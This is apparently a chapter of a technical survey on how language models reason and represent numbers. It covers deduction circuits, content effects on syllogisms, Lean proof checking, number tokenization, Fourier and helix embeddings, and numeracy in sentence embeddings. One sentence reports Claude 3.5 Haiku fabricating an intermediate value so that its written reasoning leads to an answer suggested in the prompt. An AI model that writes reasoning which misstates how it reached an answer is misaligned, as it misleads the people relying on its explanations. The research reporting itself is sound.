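The circuit that *A Implies B* (2024) found in Gemma-2-9B looks more like deduction. A typical problem has two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", and three facts: A is true, B is false and D is true. When asked about C, the model has to begin its proof with the relevant fact, "A is true". Four families of heads act in turn:

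| Heads | What they do |
|---|---|
| Rule-locating | Find the rule that ends in C |
| Rule-moving | Carry that information to the position where the answer starts |
| Fact-processing | Attend to the facts that the rule needs |
| Decision | Pick out A as the start of the proof |

Thirteen heads accounted for 94% of the model's preference for the right answer over the wrong one, and leaving out any of the four families removed most or all of the effect. The model starts most of this work only after reading the question. Mistral-7B and the larger Gemma-2-27B have similar circuits, and Gemma also has heads that respond to "and" and "or". *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) also found heads in several models that match the conditions of rules, mainly in the middle layers, and a few heads that select which rule to apply.

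A program that applied the rules would always be right, but Gemma-2-9B produced a correct proof and answer only about 83% of the time. Tiny three-layer models trained only on this problem were almost perfect, although their parts were much less neatly divided into steps. So a model whose parts match the steps of a proof isn't necessarily more reliable than one whose parts don't.

Chen, Yan and colleagues extended this work to 11 kinds of logical rule, using four models from the Qwen3, Llama and Mistral families. In all four, the facts mattered most in the early layers, the logical expressions in the middle layers and the question in the late ones. This held even when the expressions came before the facts in the prompt, but accuracy depended on the prompt order. Qwen3-8B was right 87.0% of the time when the facts came first and 74.2% when they came second, though the problems were logically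 identical and guessing would give about 50%. Chen, Yan and colleagues analysed only problems that the models solved correctly, so their account doesn't explain the failures.

The models can't have produced these results by repeating memorised sentences, because the letters and truth values varied from problem to problem. But if they were applying an explicit rule, reordering the premises wouldn't lower their scores by 13 points. They seem to have learned steps that reach a valid conclusion on many inputs but, unlike logical inference, don't guarantee one.

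### When a conclusion sounds true

The guarantee fails most visibly when the form of an argument and the plausibility of its conclusion disagree. From "all canines are cats" and "all canines are dogs", it follows that some dogs are cats (assuming there are canines). Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, built 1,280 syllogisms covering all 64 types, half with true conclusions and half with false ones, and asked models whether each was valid. These are the accuracies on the test portion:

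| Argument | Conclusion | Qwen2.5-32B, direct | Qwen2.5-32B, written steps | Qwen3-14B, direct | Qwen3-14B, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100% | 98.7% | 97.3% | 95.3% |
| Valid | False | 60.9% | 93.1% | 60.9% | 92.5% |
| Invalid | True | 67.5% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 99.1% |
| Invalid | False | 98.0% | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% |

They measure the content effect as the average advantage a model gets when plausibility agrees with validity:

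$$\text{CE}=\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(A_{\text{valid, true}}-A_{\text{valid, false}})+(A_{\text{invalid, false}}-A_{\text{invalid, true}})\big]$$

A is the accuracy on each type of argument. A score of 0 means that plausibility has no influence, and 1 means it decides every answer. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.35 when it answered directly and 0.10 when it wrote out its reasoning. Qwen3-14B fell from 0.21 to nearly zero.

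The cause seems to be that the concepts of validity and truth overlap inside the models. Bertolazzi and colleagues subtracted the average vector for arguments a model judged invalid from the average for those it judged valid, and did the same for false and true statements. The resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.64. The validity direction was much less similar to those for two unrelated judgements, with values between -0.17 and 0.17. Adding the truth direction could change a model's judgement of validity. Across ten models, those with more similar validity and truth directions also showed larger content effects.

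*Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2025) describes this as a bias towards material reasoning, which relies on meaning, over formal reasoning, which relies on structure. Psychologists were studying the same bias in people long before language models existed, so it doesn't prove that models can't reason. People usually deal with it by working on paper, and models benefit from something similar.

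### Writing the steps out and checking them

When a model writes "Russ is married to Hay", the name Hay becomes part of the text. The model can then look up Hay's birthplace starting from the first layer, so it no longer matters where in the model each fact is stored. The models that Balesni and colleagues trained could answer questions when they wrote out the steps, but failed completely on the same questions when they didn't.

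But the model generates its written steps through the same next-token process as any other text, and they may not show how it found its answer. Lindsey and colleagues observed Claude 3.5 Haiku start from an answer suggested in the prompt and make up an intermediate value that would lead to it. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that the real reasoning takes place in the internal vectors, partly because researchers have improved models' accuracy by steering those vectors without any written steps. The paper also notes that some of these experiments did not give both methods the same amount of computation.

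If a separate program checks the steps, it doesn't matter how the model came up with them. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) describes an entry in a competition that scored systems on both accuracy and content effect. On its own, the small model Qwen 3 4B was poor at syllogisms and strongly influenced by their content. It became useful when it only translated each syllogism into formulas and a logic prover did the rest. Another entry, *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026), also added formal verification to language models.

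A proof assistant such as Lean does this for mathematics. It is a program with a small set of fixed rules, and it accepts a proof only if every step follows from them. In Lean, the proof about the pilots fits on one line:

`fun x h => h2 x (h1 x h)`

Here h1 is the premise that every pilot is a person, h2 is the premise that every person is blond, and h is the assumption that x is a pilot. Applying h1 to h proves that x is a person, and applying h2 to that result proves that x is blond. Lean checks that each step fits the next, regardless of whether pilots are actually blond. If a model tried to prove that all cats are dogs because both are animals, Lean would reject every attempt. Lean's check is explicit inference, whether the model found its proof by pattern matching, a lucky guess or something close to deduction.

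The check covers only the formal statement, and a model may translate the original question wrongly. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* warns that translating even syllogisms can cause problems. Bertolazzi and colleagues count this argument as valid: all labradors are canines, all labradors are dogs, therefore some dogs are canines. In modern logic, "all labradors are dogs" is true even if no labradors exist, so a prover would reject the argument unless the translation included the premise that at least one labrador exists.

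## How are numbers represented inside a language model?

A number, like a word, reaches the model as one or more tokens. The entry number for 347 doesn't indicate that 347 comes after 346 or ends in 7, so the model has to learn such facts from text. For longer numbers, it also has to combine several tokens to get the value.

### How tokenizers cut numbers

Merging by frequency gives erratic results with digits. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, show that GPT-3's tokenizer had single tokens for some three-digit numbers and not for others, and that it cut four-digit numbers in several different ways. Developers of later models mostly switched to a fixed rule for digits:

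| Scheme | 1234567 becomes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Learned merges | depends on the number | GPT-3, GPT-J |
| Groups of three from the left | 123, 456, 7 | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3, OLMo 2 |
| Single digits | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 |

According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's recent open models also have a token for every number of up to three digits. Anthropic seems to have changed schemes, since Singh and Strouse list Claude 2.1, from 2023, under learned merges, while later evidence fits a different method. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) recorded the token counts that two Claude models reported in September 2026 as a number grew one digit at a time. The count rose at the first digit and at every third digit after it, up to the fortieth, which fits groups of three from the left.

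Tokenizers split even small numbers differently. Llama 3 uses one token each for 99 and 100, while Gemma and Qwen use two tokens for 99 and three for 100 (*Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, 2026).

In all of these schemes, the value of a token depends on what comes after it. A token with the value v that has k more digits of the whole number after it contributes v × 10ᵏ:

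$$1234567 = 123\times10^4 + 456\times10^1 + 7$$

$$12345678 = 123\times10^5 + 456\times10^2 + 78$$

Adding a digit to the end of 123456 makes the tokens 123 and 456 worth ten times as much. *Benford's Curse* (2025) includes an example of one token having two values in the same number. A tokenizer that groups digits in threes from the left splits 2718281.828459045 into 271, 828, 1, the decimal point, 828, 459 and 045. The first 828 stands for 8,280 and the second for 0.828.

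Attention only reaches earlier tokens, so the vector at 123 can't contain that token's place value. The model can work it out only after the number ends. A group of one or two digits marks the end, because the tokenizer would otherwise have made the group longer. After a full group of three, or after a single digit in the other scheme, only the next token shows whether the number has ended. Grouping from the right would split 1234567 into 1, 234 and 567, so the last group would always count ones and the group before it thousands. Writing the number with commas has the same effect, and it also changes how accurately models add, as a later section explains.

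The choice of tokens also determines how much a model has to work out in one step. In *When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) trained small transformers on sums such as 347 + 231 = 578. A model that writes whole numbers as single tokens must pick 578 from 1,000 candidates at once, while a model that writes one digit at a time picks from ten candidates three times. They wrote all numbers backwards, so that no digit of the sum depended on a later one, and tested whole-number and single-digit tokens separately for the input and the output.

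When models output the whole number at once, a probe at the equals sign could read all three digits of the sum by the last layer. When they output one digit at a time, the probe could read only the next digit, and its accuracy on the other two stayed close to chance. How the input was split made little difference. Models can therefore differ internally because their tokenizers do, but 83 of the 120 papers on numerical tasks that Baeumel and colleagues surveyed compared both kinds of model without mentioning this.

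### Building a number out of waves

A vector could store a number in one entry that grows with the number, but nearby numbers would then be easy to confuse. If 347 were stored as 0.347 and 348 as 0.348, an error of only 0.001 would turn one into the other.

Waves allow much larger errors. Imagine a clock face with T marks and a hand that moves one mark forward for each number. At the number n, the hand's position is

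$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi n}{T},\;\sin\frac{2\pi n}{T}\right)$$

After T steps the hand is back where it started, so it shows the remainder when n is divided by T and nothing else. Here are four such clocks for 347:

| Period T | Remainder | Angle | Cosine | Sine | Gap between marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 180° | −1.00 | 0.00 | 180° |
| 5 | 2 | 144° | −0.81 | 0.59 | 72° |
| 10 | 7 | 252° | −0.31 | −0.95 | 36° |
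| 100 | 47 | 169.2° | −0.98 | 0.19 | 3.6° |

Each of the four clocks has the same reading for 247, 347 and 447, because each returns to the same position after 100 numbers. We therefore add a linear term, an entry that grows with the number, to indicate the number's rough size. A very slow wave would also work.

Together, the three readings can give the exact number even when each is inaccurate. Suppose the linear term reads 330 and is off by up to 40, so the number lies between 290 and 370. Suppose also that each angle is off by up to 10°. The clock with period 100 reads 175°, so the true angle is between 165° and 185°, and the last two digits are between 46 and 51. The clock with period 10 reads 245°, which is closest to the mark for 7, so the last digit is 7. The only number from 46 to 51 that ends in 7 is 47, and the only number from 290 to 370 that ends in 47 is 347.

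The clocks with periods 2 and 5 add no information, since the last digit already determines both remainders. But their marks are farther apart, so they are harder to misread. If noise pushed the period-10 hand from 7 to 8, the period-2 clock would still show an odd number.

### What trained embeddings contain

To look for such waves in a real model, researchers put the embeddings of the number tokens in order and measure how strongly each period is present. For N numbers with embeddings e(n), the Fourier transform does this:

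$$F_{1/T}=\frac{1}{\sqrt N}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}e(n)\,e^{-2\pi i n/T}$$

The vector F is long when the embeddings contain a wave that repeats every T numbers. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found clear peaks at periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2 XL, and similar peaks in other models. A wave with period 2.5 repeats twice every five numbers, so it also depends only on the remainder after division by 5.

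These embeddings are useful for arithmetic. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on addition from random weights, it reached 54% accuracy. When they gave it the embeddings of a model trained on ordinary text and initialized its other weights randomly, it reached 100% in all five runs.

A peak alone doesn't show that a model has a usable remainder, though. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same peaks in every system they examined, including word vectors from the 2010s. The peaks even appear in a plain list of how often each number occurs in text, probably because people write round numbers more often than others.

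They then trained a transformer and an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text one step at a time, on the same 10 billion tokens. A linear probe had to find the remainder after division by T in each number's embedding. They scored it with

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T}$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. For the last digit, the transformer scored 0.85 and the LSTM about 0, although the LSTM's wave with period 10 was stronger.

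Fu and colleagues explain this with an embedding that has only one entry:

$$e(n)=A\,(n\bmod 10)+B\,\lfloor n/10\rfloor$$

If A is 5 and B is 0.03, the numbers up to 999 that end in 7 all lie between 35 and 38, and those that end in 8 start at 40, so a linear probe can easily separate them. If B is 31 instead, the numbers ending in 7 lie at 35, 66, 97 and so on up to 3,104, with the other numbers scattered among them. The wave with period 10 is equally strong in both cases, but a linear probe can do barely better than guessing in the second.

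Well-known transformers pass this test for the last digit. These are the scores for remainders after division by three different numbers:

| Model | Parameters | By 10 | By 3 | By 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 124 million | 1.00 | −0.04 | −0.09 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.84 |

The periods 2, 5 and 10 come from writing numbers in base 10. When Fu and colleagues trained models on addition in base 15, the embeddings encoded remainders after division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, they found no usable remainders. They think this is because 16, unlike 10 and 15, isn't a product of two smaller numbers with no common factor, so the model can't split the task into two easier ones.

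In ordinary text, the words around a number help the model learn its remainder. When Fu and colleagues replaced the numbers in each text with numbers from other texts, the score for the last digit fell from 0.85 to 0.29. Nearby numbers also help, as the score was 0.45 when the model could see only one number at a time.

### The helix

A single clock combined with a linear term makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. As the number grows, the vector goes round in a circle and also moves steadily forward. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed that models represent numbers on a generalised helix, with four circles and one line:

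$$h(a)=C\left[a,\;\cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\;\sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{2},\;\dots,\;\cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{100},\;\sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{100}\right]^{T}$$

Here h(a) is the residual stream at the number a in the prompt "a + b =", and the periods are 2, 5, 10 and 100. The matrix C maps the nine functions into the model's dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted C by regression for the numbers from 0 to 99 in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

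To find out whether GPT-J uses the helix, they gave it a problem with a different first number and replaced that number's vector with the fitted helix for a. They then measured how much the logit of the right answer for a rose. For comparison, they inserted the real vector, a version that kept only the nine directions in which the vectors vary most, and a polynomial with nine terms. They used the same method for other operations:

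| Task | Real vector | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

For addition and subtraction, the helix keeps most of the information the model needs. (A later section explains how the model turns two helices into a sum.) For multiplication and division, the helix does worse than the nine main directions, so the vectors must contain other information that matters for those operations. As a control, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in shuffled order, and that helix did not keep the information the model needs.

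The helix also covers only numbers below 100. In GPT-J, the vectors' values along the direction in which they vary most show a sharp break at 100, which suggests the model represents three-digit numbers differently.

### A circle for each digit

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes that models make. When adding 132 + 238 + 324 + 139, which is 833, models are more likely to write 633 or 823, each with one wrong digit, than closer numbers such as 831 or 834. If a model stored values on a line with some noise, its wrong answers would mostly be close to the correct one. When Llama 3 8B added four to eight numbers, about 80% of its errors affected a single digit, often not the last.

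The model also had to pick the larger of two numbers that differed in only one digit. It was right 94% of the time when the last digit differed, 97% when the tens digit did and 92% when the hundreds digit did. If the model represented numbers as positions on a noisy line, 121 and 621 would be much easier to tell apart than 121 and 126.

Levy and Geva therefore trained a separate probe for each digit. Each probe maps the model's vector to a circle with ten marks. They used numbers up to 2,000 and tested the probes on numbers not used in training. Averaged over the layers from the third on, the probes got every digit right for 91% of the numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. A probe that used a single circle with 2,000 marks for the whole value was right less than 1% of the time. The marks on that circle are only 0.18° apart, compared with 36° on the circle for a digit.

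Levy and Geva also changed digits inside Llama 3 8B. In the prompt "375 + 0 =", they rotated the circular representation of the tens digit by half a turn, which should change 7 to 2 and make the model answer 325. Depending on the digit, the model gave exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, and an answer close to it about half the time. A similar intervention on a linear representation worked less than 1% of the time. To explain the low success rates, Levy and Geva suggest that the model may also store the number in other ways, or that some information may have moved to later positions before they intervened.

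The digit circles and the helix are partly the same thing. The circle for the last digit is the wave with period 10. One can read the tens digit from a wave with period 100 by rotating its circle through a fixed angle and rounding to the nearest of ten evenly spaced points. Values near a boundary, such as 39 and 40, require more precision or information about the last digit. A probe for digits and a probe for waves can therefore both succeed on the same vector, so their success doesn't show which description is closer to what the model does.

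### Why linear probes missed the exact value

Before this work, researchers often used linear probes to look for a number's value. The probes' estimates rose with the true value but were rarely exactly right, so models seemed to store numbers imprecisely.

A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the entries in a vector. If some entries are waves with periods 2, 5, 10 and 100, any weighted sum of them repeats every 100 numbers, so it is the same for 247 and 347. The probe has to rely on whatever grows with the number, which gives only a rough size, but its estimate has to be within 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 999 to round to the right number. The embedding contains the information needed for the exact value, but in a form that a linear probe can't use.

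In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) compared four probes on the same embeddings. Two were linear, one predicting the number's value and the other its logarithm. The other two compared the embedding with a pattern for each of the 1,000 candidate numbers and chose the best match. One used the candidates' binary digits as patterns and the other used sine and cosine waves. Each number has only one embedding, so the researchers always tested the probes on numbers outside the training set.

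The wave probe was the best in nearly every model, with almost perfect accuracy across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters. It scored zero on random vectors and on embeddings that Kadlčík and colleagues had assigned to the wrong numbers, so it isn't simply powerful enough to find numbers anywhere.

The exception was OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings hardly resemble waves. The probe did badly on it, yet the model got only 0.05% of additions wrong, so a model can evidently add well without this pattern in its embeddings.

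In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted the embeddings of these numbers until the probe read them correctly. The error rate on additions involving them fell from 17.6% to 13.0%. The experiment covered only four numbers, but it suggests that a badly formed embedding can itself cause mistakes.

### The same waves in different models and layers

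Most of these experiments used bare numbers or simple sums. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, extended them to ordinary text and compared models directly. They ranked by strength the waves in the number embeddings of eight models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Phi 4 families. The 63 strongest waves were the same in every model. The team chose 63 because it was the largest number with perfect agreement, so the figure means little, but agreement was much lower for ordinary tokens at the same cutoff. In most pairs of models, the same numbers also had similar embeddings.

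Their new probe has a stricter form than the one from Kadlčík and colleagues. Each of its features has to be a single sine wave over the candidate numbers r:

$$S(r)=w_a\,\sin(w_\phi+w_f\,r)$$

The probe learns the strength, shift and frequency of each wave. Štefánik and colleagues trained it on vectors from every layer of six models as the models read about 700,000 passages, including recipes, medical codes, dates and word problems. Both wave probes were more than 80% accurate in almost every case and more than 90% in most. The weak results were mainly in the first and last layers, where the information about a number is spread over many features that the model also uses for other words, while the middle layers concentrate it in a few features.

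In Llama 3.2 1B, a probe trained on natural text also worked on artificial arithmetic prompts, but one trained on arithmetic prompts did poorly on natural text. Probes trained on artificial prompts may therefore be misleading about how well a model represents numbers in ordinary use.

A probe trained on one layer of this model usually worked on the others too, except for the first and last. When Štefánik and colleagues trained a probe on all layers but one, it was close to 100% accurate on the omitted layer for nearly all middle layers of the six models. This seems to be mainly because the residual stream carries the number forward. Attention's output mostly lacks the wave pattern, and the MLP after it restores much of the pattern.

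The same probe works for some other ordered lists. The researchers left each day of the week out of the probe's training in turn, and it correctly identified six of the seven missing days in each of six models. For months it got 11 of 12. It always missed the first item in the list, Monday or January. When the researchers reversed the order, it missed Sunday and December instead, so they suspect the probe has a flaw at the value zero.

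"Universal" is still a strong word for these results. The three model families are all mainly English, and because of limited hardware, Štefánik and colleagues left out models above 30 billion parameters, including OLMo 2 32B, the one known exception.

### Numbers that need several tokens

In models like Llama 3, every number from 0 to 999 has its own token, and that token's embedding usually contains the exact value, even before the first layer processes it. A longer number is split into several tokens, so it has no single embedding. The model has to combine the pieces at a later position, as it does with a split word, but it also has to work out each piece's place value. Models with single-digit tokens have to do this for every number from 10 up.

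Models combine the tokens of a short number well. Levy and Geva's probes, which had to identify the digit in each position, did about as well on Mistral 7B, which splits 1,999 into four tokens, as on Llama 3 8B, which splits it into two. The probes could recover the digits only after the first few layers, which is consistent with the model first having to collect them from separate tokens.

Fu and colleagues tested numbers up to 999,999 by reading remainders from a middle layer at the last token. For the remainder after division by 1,000, Llama 3 8B scored 0.92. But the tokenizer splits a six-digit number into two groups of three digits, and the second group is that remainder, so the score is weaker evidence than it seems that the model combines the groups. The remainder after division by 7 depends on the whole number, and the model scored about 0 on it. It also fails on this remainder for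 numbers that are a single token, so the test doesn't show whether the model has assembled a longer number's value from its tokens.

Štefánik and colleagues tested whether all of a number's tokens could be read from the vector at its last token. They inserted numbers of two to six tokens into news articles published after Llama 3.2 1B was trained, gave the articles to the model, and applied wave probes to that vector. They recovered the second-to-last token 99% of the time. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers of more than three tokens, which means a billion or more, and was close to zero for a token five tokens before the last.

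A tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, is poorly suited to numbers. It recovered at most half of the earlier number pieces and none from more than two tokens back, though it could recover some ordinary words from five tokens back. Someone using only this lens would wrongly conclude that models keep track of earlier words better than earlier digits.

When a number is very long, its last token no longer holds all of it, but later tokens can still attend to each group of digits at its own position in the text. The model then has to retrieve each group separately and match it to the right power of ten.

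## Why do sentence embeddings often miss the difference between two numbers?

Inside a language model, the vector at a number usually contains the number's exact value. But a search engine that compares a question with millions of documents can't keep every internal vector, so it often stores just one per text, called a sentence embedding. "Market share grew by 2%" and "Market share grew by 20%" can have almost the same sentence embedding.

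### How a text becomes one vector

An embedding model is usually a transformer that reads the text as a language model would and then combines its final-layer vectors. The simplest way to combine them is mean pooling, which averages the vectors h of all n tokens:

$$z=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}h_t$$

Other models keep only the vector at the last token. To compare two texts, a program computes the cosine similarity of their embeddings.

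With mean pooling, a single number has little influence on the sentence embedding. Suppose two sentences have nine tokens each and differ only in one token, the number. If all the token vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, the cosine similarity of the two averages is 8/9, or 0.89. If the vectors for the two numbers instead have a cosine similarity of 0.8, the similarity of the averages rises to 8.8/9, or 0.98. In a real model, attention can carry information about the number to other positions, but the model learns to do this only if it lowers the training loss.

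Most embedding models learn by contrast: training pulls matching texts together and pushes other texts apart. Qiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TabEmbed*, use a typical penalty:

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(q,d^+)/\tau}+\sum_{d^-}e^{s(q,d^-)/\tau}}$$

Here s is the cosine similarity, q is a question, d⁺ is a text that answers it, each d⁻ is a text that doesn't, and τ is a small constant. Suppose τ is 0.05 and the right text has a similarity of 0.90. If the only wrong text is a recipe with a similarity of 0.30, the penalty is about 0.000006, so the model learns almost nothing from this example. If the wrong text is instead the right text with a different number, and its similarity is 0.89, the penalty is 0.60. The wrong texts are often the answers to other questions in the same training batch, so they rarely require the model to distinguish between numbers.

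A high cosine similarity doesn't prove that a model has missed a difference, because the scale varies between models. According to *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), a value of 0.8 corresponds to a human similarity rating of 0.763 for one model and 0.189 for another. A more informative test is whether a model ranks the right text above the wrong one.

### A thousand questions about numbers

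Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, built such a test, EmbedNum-1K. It has 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in the number. For "Who owns over 15% of the company?", the answers are that Alice owns a 20% stake and that she owns a 5% stake. A model is right if the question's embedding is closer to that of the correct answer than to that of the wrong one. Half the questions ask for a value above a threshold and half for one below it.

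The team also rewrote the whole set in 17 other number formats. Across all formats, the 13 models they tested were right 54% of the time on average, when guessing would give 50%. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, while those built on smaller, older encoders averaged 51%. The averages hide some better results:

| Format | Example | Average of 13 models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
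| Whole numbers, 1 to 999 | 235 | 51.9% | 53.7% (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |
| One digit | 8 | 55.9% | 62.5% (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |
| Four digits | 3035 | 50.0% | 52.3% (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |
| Two decimal places | 8.67 | 51.1% | 53.8% (text-embedding-3-small) |
| Hundreds | 800 | 51.9% | 55.8% (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |
| Tenths | 0.8 | 61.6% | 74.2% (NV-Embed-v2) |
| Hundredths | 0.08 | 58.3% | 70.6% (NV-Embed-v2) |
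| Percentages | 8% | 59.7% | 69.9% (Qwen3-Embedding-8B) |

With 1,000 questions, guessing scores between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time, so even the best model was barely better than chance on ordinary whole numbers. On tenths and percentages, the best models' embeddings clearly captured some information about the values. Individual models scored differently on percentages and hundredths, even though 8% and 0.08 are the same number. Fin-E5, a model adapted to finance, scored 67.9% on percentages and 58.4% on hundredths, while gte-Qwen2-7B did better on hundredths.

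The models were also much better at "above" questions than at "below" questions. A model that always preferred the larger number would get every "above" question right and every "below" question wrong, scoring 50% overall.

Newer models don't seem to have solved the problem. Opitz and Michail (2026), in *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways*, gave 24 models short phrases such as "2 meters" and checked whether similarity fell as the physical distance grew. For example, a model earned a point if it placed 2 meters closer to 2.5 meters than to 7 meters. The average score was 68.1% and the best was 75.4%, while guessing would score 50%. Larger and newer models weren't clearly better. The Qwen3 embedding models with 0.6, 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 69.4%, 69.9% and 68.8%.

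The errors suggest that the models rely on spelling. Two widely used models placed 2.5 meters closer to 7.5 meters than to 3 meters. In 19 of the 24 models, similarity followed the characters in the phrases more closely than it followed the values.

### Tokenization explains only part of it

Deng and colleagues suspect that splitting a number into several tokens disrupts information about its size. This fits the poor results for 3035 and 8.67. But most tokenizers also split 0.8 into a zero, a point and an 8, and models did better on numbers like this than on single digits, which are one token each.

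The team also found that accuracy fell as the number of significant digits rose. That can't be the whole explanation either, since average accuracy was still close to chance for numbers with only one significant digit, such as 800. Writing numbers as words, which usually have familiar tokens, helped most models slightly, but their accuracy remained low.

### Training on near misses

If training is the main cause, the same models should improve when the wrong texts in training differ from the right ones in their numbers. Qiang and colleagues tested this with table rows written as sentences. They further trained the Qwen3 embedding models on 600,000 examples, most of which paired a condition such as "Price less than 50.25" with a row that met it. For the wrong texts, they searched for rows that looked similar to the query but violated the condition.

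Each model's score measures how well it ranked the right rows among its first ten results, with 100 for a perfect ranking. Further training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 34.2 to 75.8. Some of this gain came from learning about tables and categories, and numbers remained the hardest part. After the further training, the smallest model scored 46 on numerical conditions and 85 on categorical ones. Still, the architecture didn't change, so the original training must have left a good deal of room for improvement.

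Another experiment reached a similar result without contrastive training. In the number 0.4271, adding one to the first decimal digit changes the value 1,000 times as much as adding one to the fourth. *MoMaTune* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made such changes in records of physics measurements and averaged the final-layer vectors of Qwen2.5-1.5B, an ordinary language model. Changing the first digit moved the average only 2.08 times as far as changing the fourth. After the model was trained to predict the next token in similar records, the ratio rose to 17.82. The ratio need not be exactly 1,000, but the model had clearly become more sensitive to place value, even though the tokenizer and pooling were unchanged.

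Training for similarity may remove some numerical information. Lyu and colleagues used embeddings of numerical records to predict other properties of each record. Across eight datasets, averaged vectors from Qwen3-8B scored 0.711, while Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is trained for similarity, scored 0.672. The embedding model also used a different pooling method, so its training may not explain the whole difference.

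Training on more text about numbers doesn't necessarily help embeddings distinguish them. Deng and colleagues found no clear benefit from adapting a model to finance, and no consistent advantage for numbers that probably appeared more often in training. For a model to learn the difference between two numbers, its training task has to depend on that difference.

Training an embedding model to distinguish numbers may make it worse at general search. In *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization*, Ralev, Baral and colleagues (2026) trained four models to separate sentences with similar words but different meanings, for example because of a negation or a change in word order. The models' scores on general search tasks fell by 8% to 9% in three cases and by 40% in the fourth. Ralev and colleagues didn't test numbers, but training on them could have a similar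 effect, because a general search for news about market share should find both the 2% story and the 20% story.

### Search without pooling

ColBERT, a search model, avoids pooling by keeping a vector for every token. For each token vector qᵢ in the question, it finds the most similar token vector dⱼ in the document, and then adds up the results:

$$S(Q,D)=\sum_i\max_j\;q_i\cdot d_j$$

Pooling doesn't seem to be the main problem, because ColBERT struggles with numbers even without it. Fujimaki and Kato (2026) tested ColBERT in *NumColBERT* on financial searches with numerical conditions, and it scored only 0.30 out of 1 on the same kind of ranking measure that Qiang and colleagues used. Further training on such searches raised the score to 0.50.

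However, the sum still gives a number little weight because a condition usually takes up only one or two tokens. A sentence with the wrong number can therefore score highest by matching the other words well. To address this, Fujimaki and Kato trained their own model, NumColBERT, to multiply the vectors of important number tokens by a larger factor. They also added a training task that brings questions closer to documents with matching quantities. The full model scored 0.59, compared with 0.55 without the multiplication and 0.52 without the extra training task. Averaging makes a number easier to lose, but keeping its vector doesn't help much unless the model has learned to use it.

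### Is one vector too small?

Deng and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text takes up most of an embedding's capacity. They put the numbers from 1 to 1,000 into a sentence about a shareholder and compared the embeddings for neighbouring numbers. The similarities were close to 1, and higher than when the model received the numbers alone. Neighbouring numbers ought to have similar embeddings anyway, but models also answered more questions correctly when the team shortened the questions to the form "Which number is above 200?". So the surrounding text does weaken the effect of the number. This could be because the vector has no room for the number, or because the comparison gives the number too little weight.

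Sadeghi, Momtazi and Safabakhsh (2026), in *Neural Isomorphic Fields*, give a limit on how many digits a vector can hold. Suppose a decoder still recovers the right number when noise moves its vector by less than ρ. Each number then has a ball of radius ρ to itself. The balls can't overlap, because a vector in two of them would have to decode to two different numbers. If no vector is longer than B, all the balls fit inside a larger ball of radius B + ρ. In d dimensions, volume grows with the d-th power of the radius, and there are 10ᴺ whole numbers with up to N digits, so

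$$10^N\rho^d\le(B+\rho)^d,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad N\le d\,\log_{10}\!\left(1+\frac{B}{\rho}\right)$$

Models often store vectors in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, and rounding to this format can move a vector by up to B/256. For the number to be recoverable after rounding, its digit count N can be at most 2.41d, where d is the number of entries in the vector. The limit is about 925 digits for a small embedding with 384 entries and more than 9,800 digits for one with 4,096.

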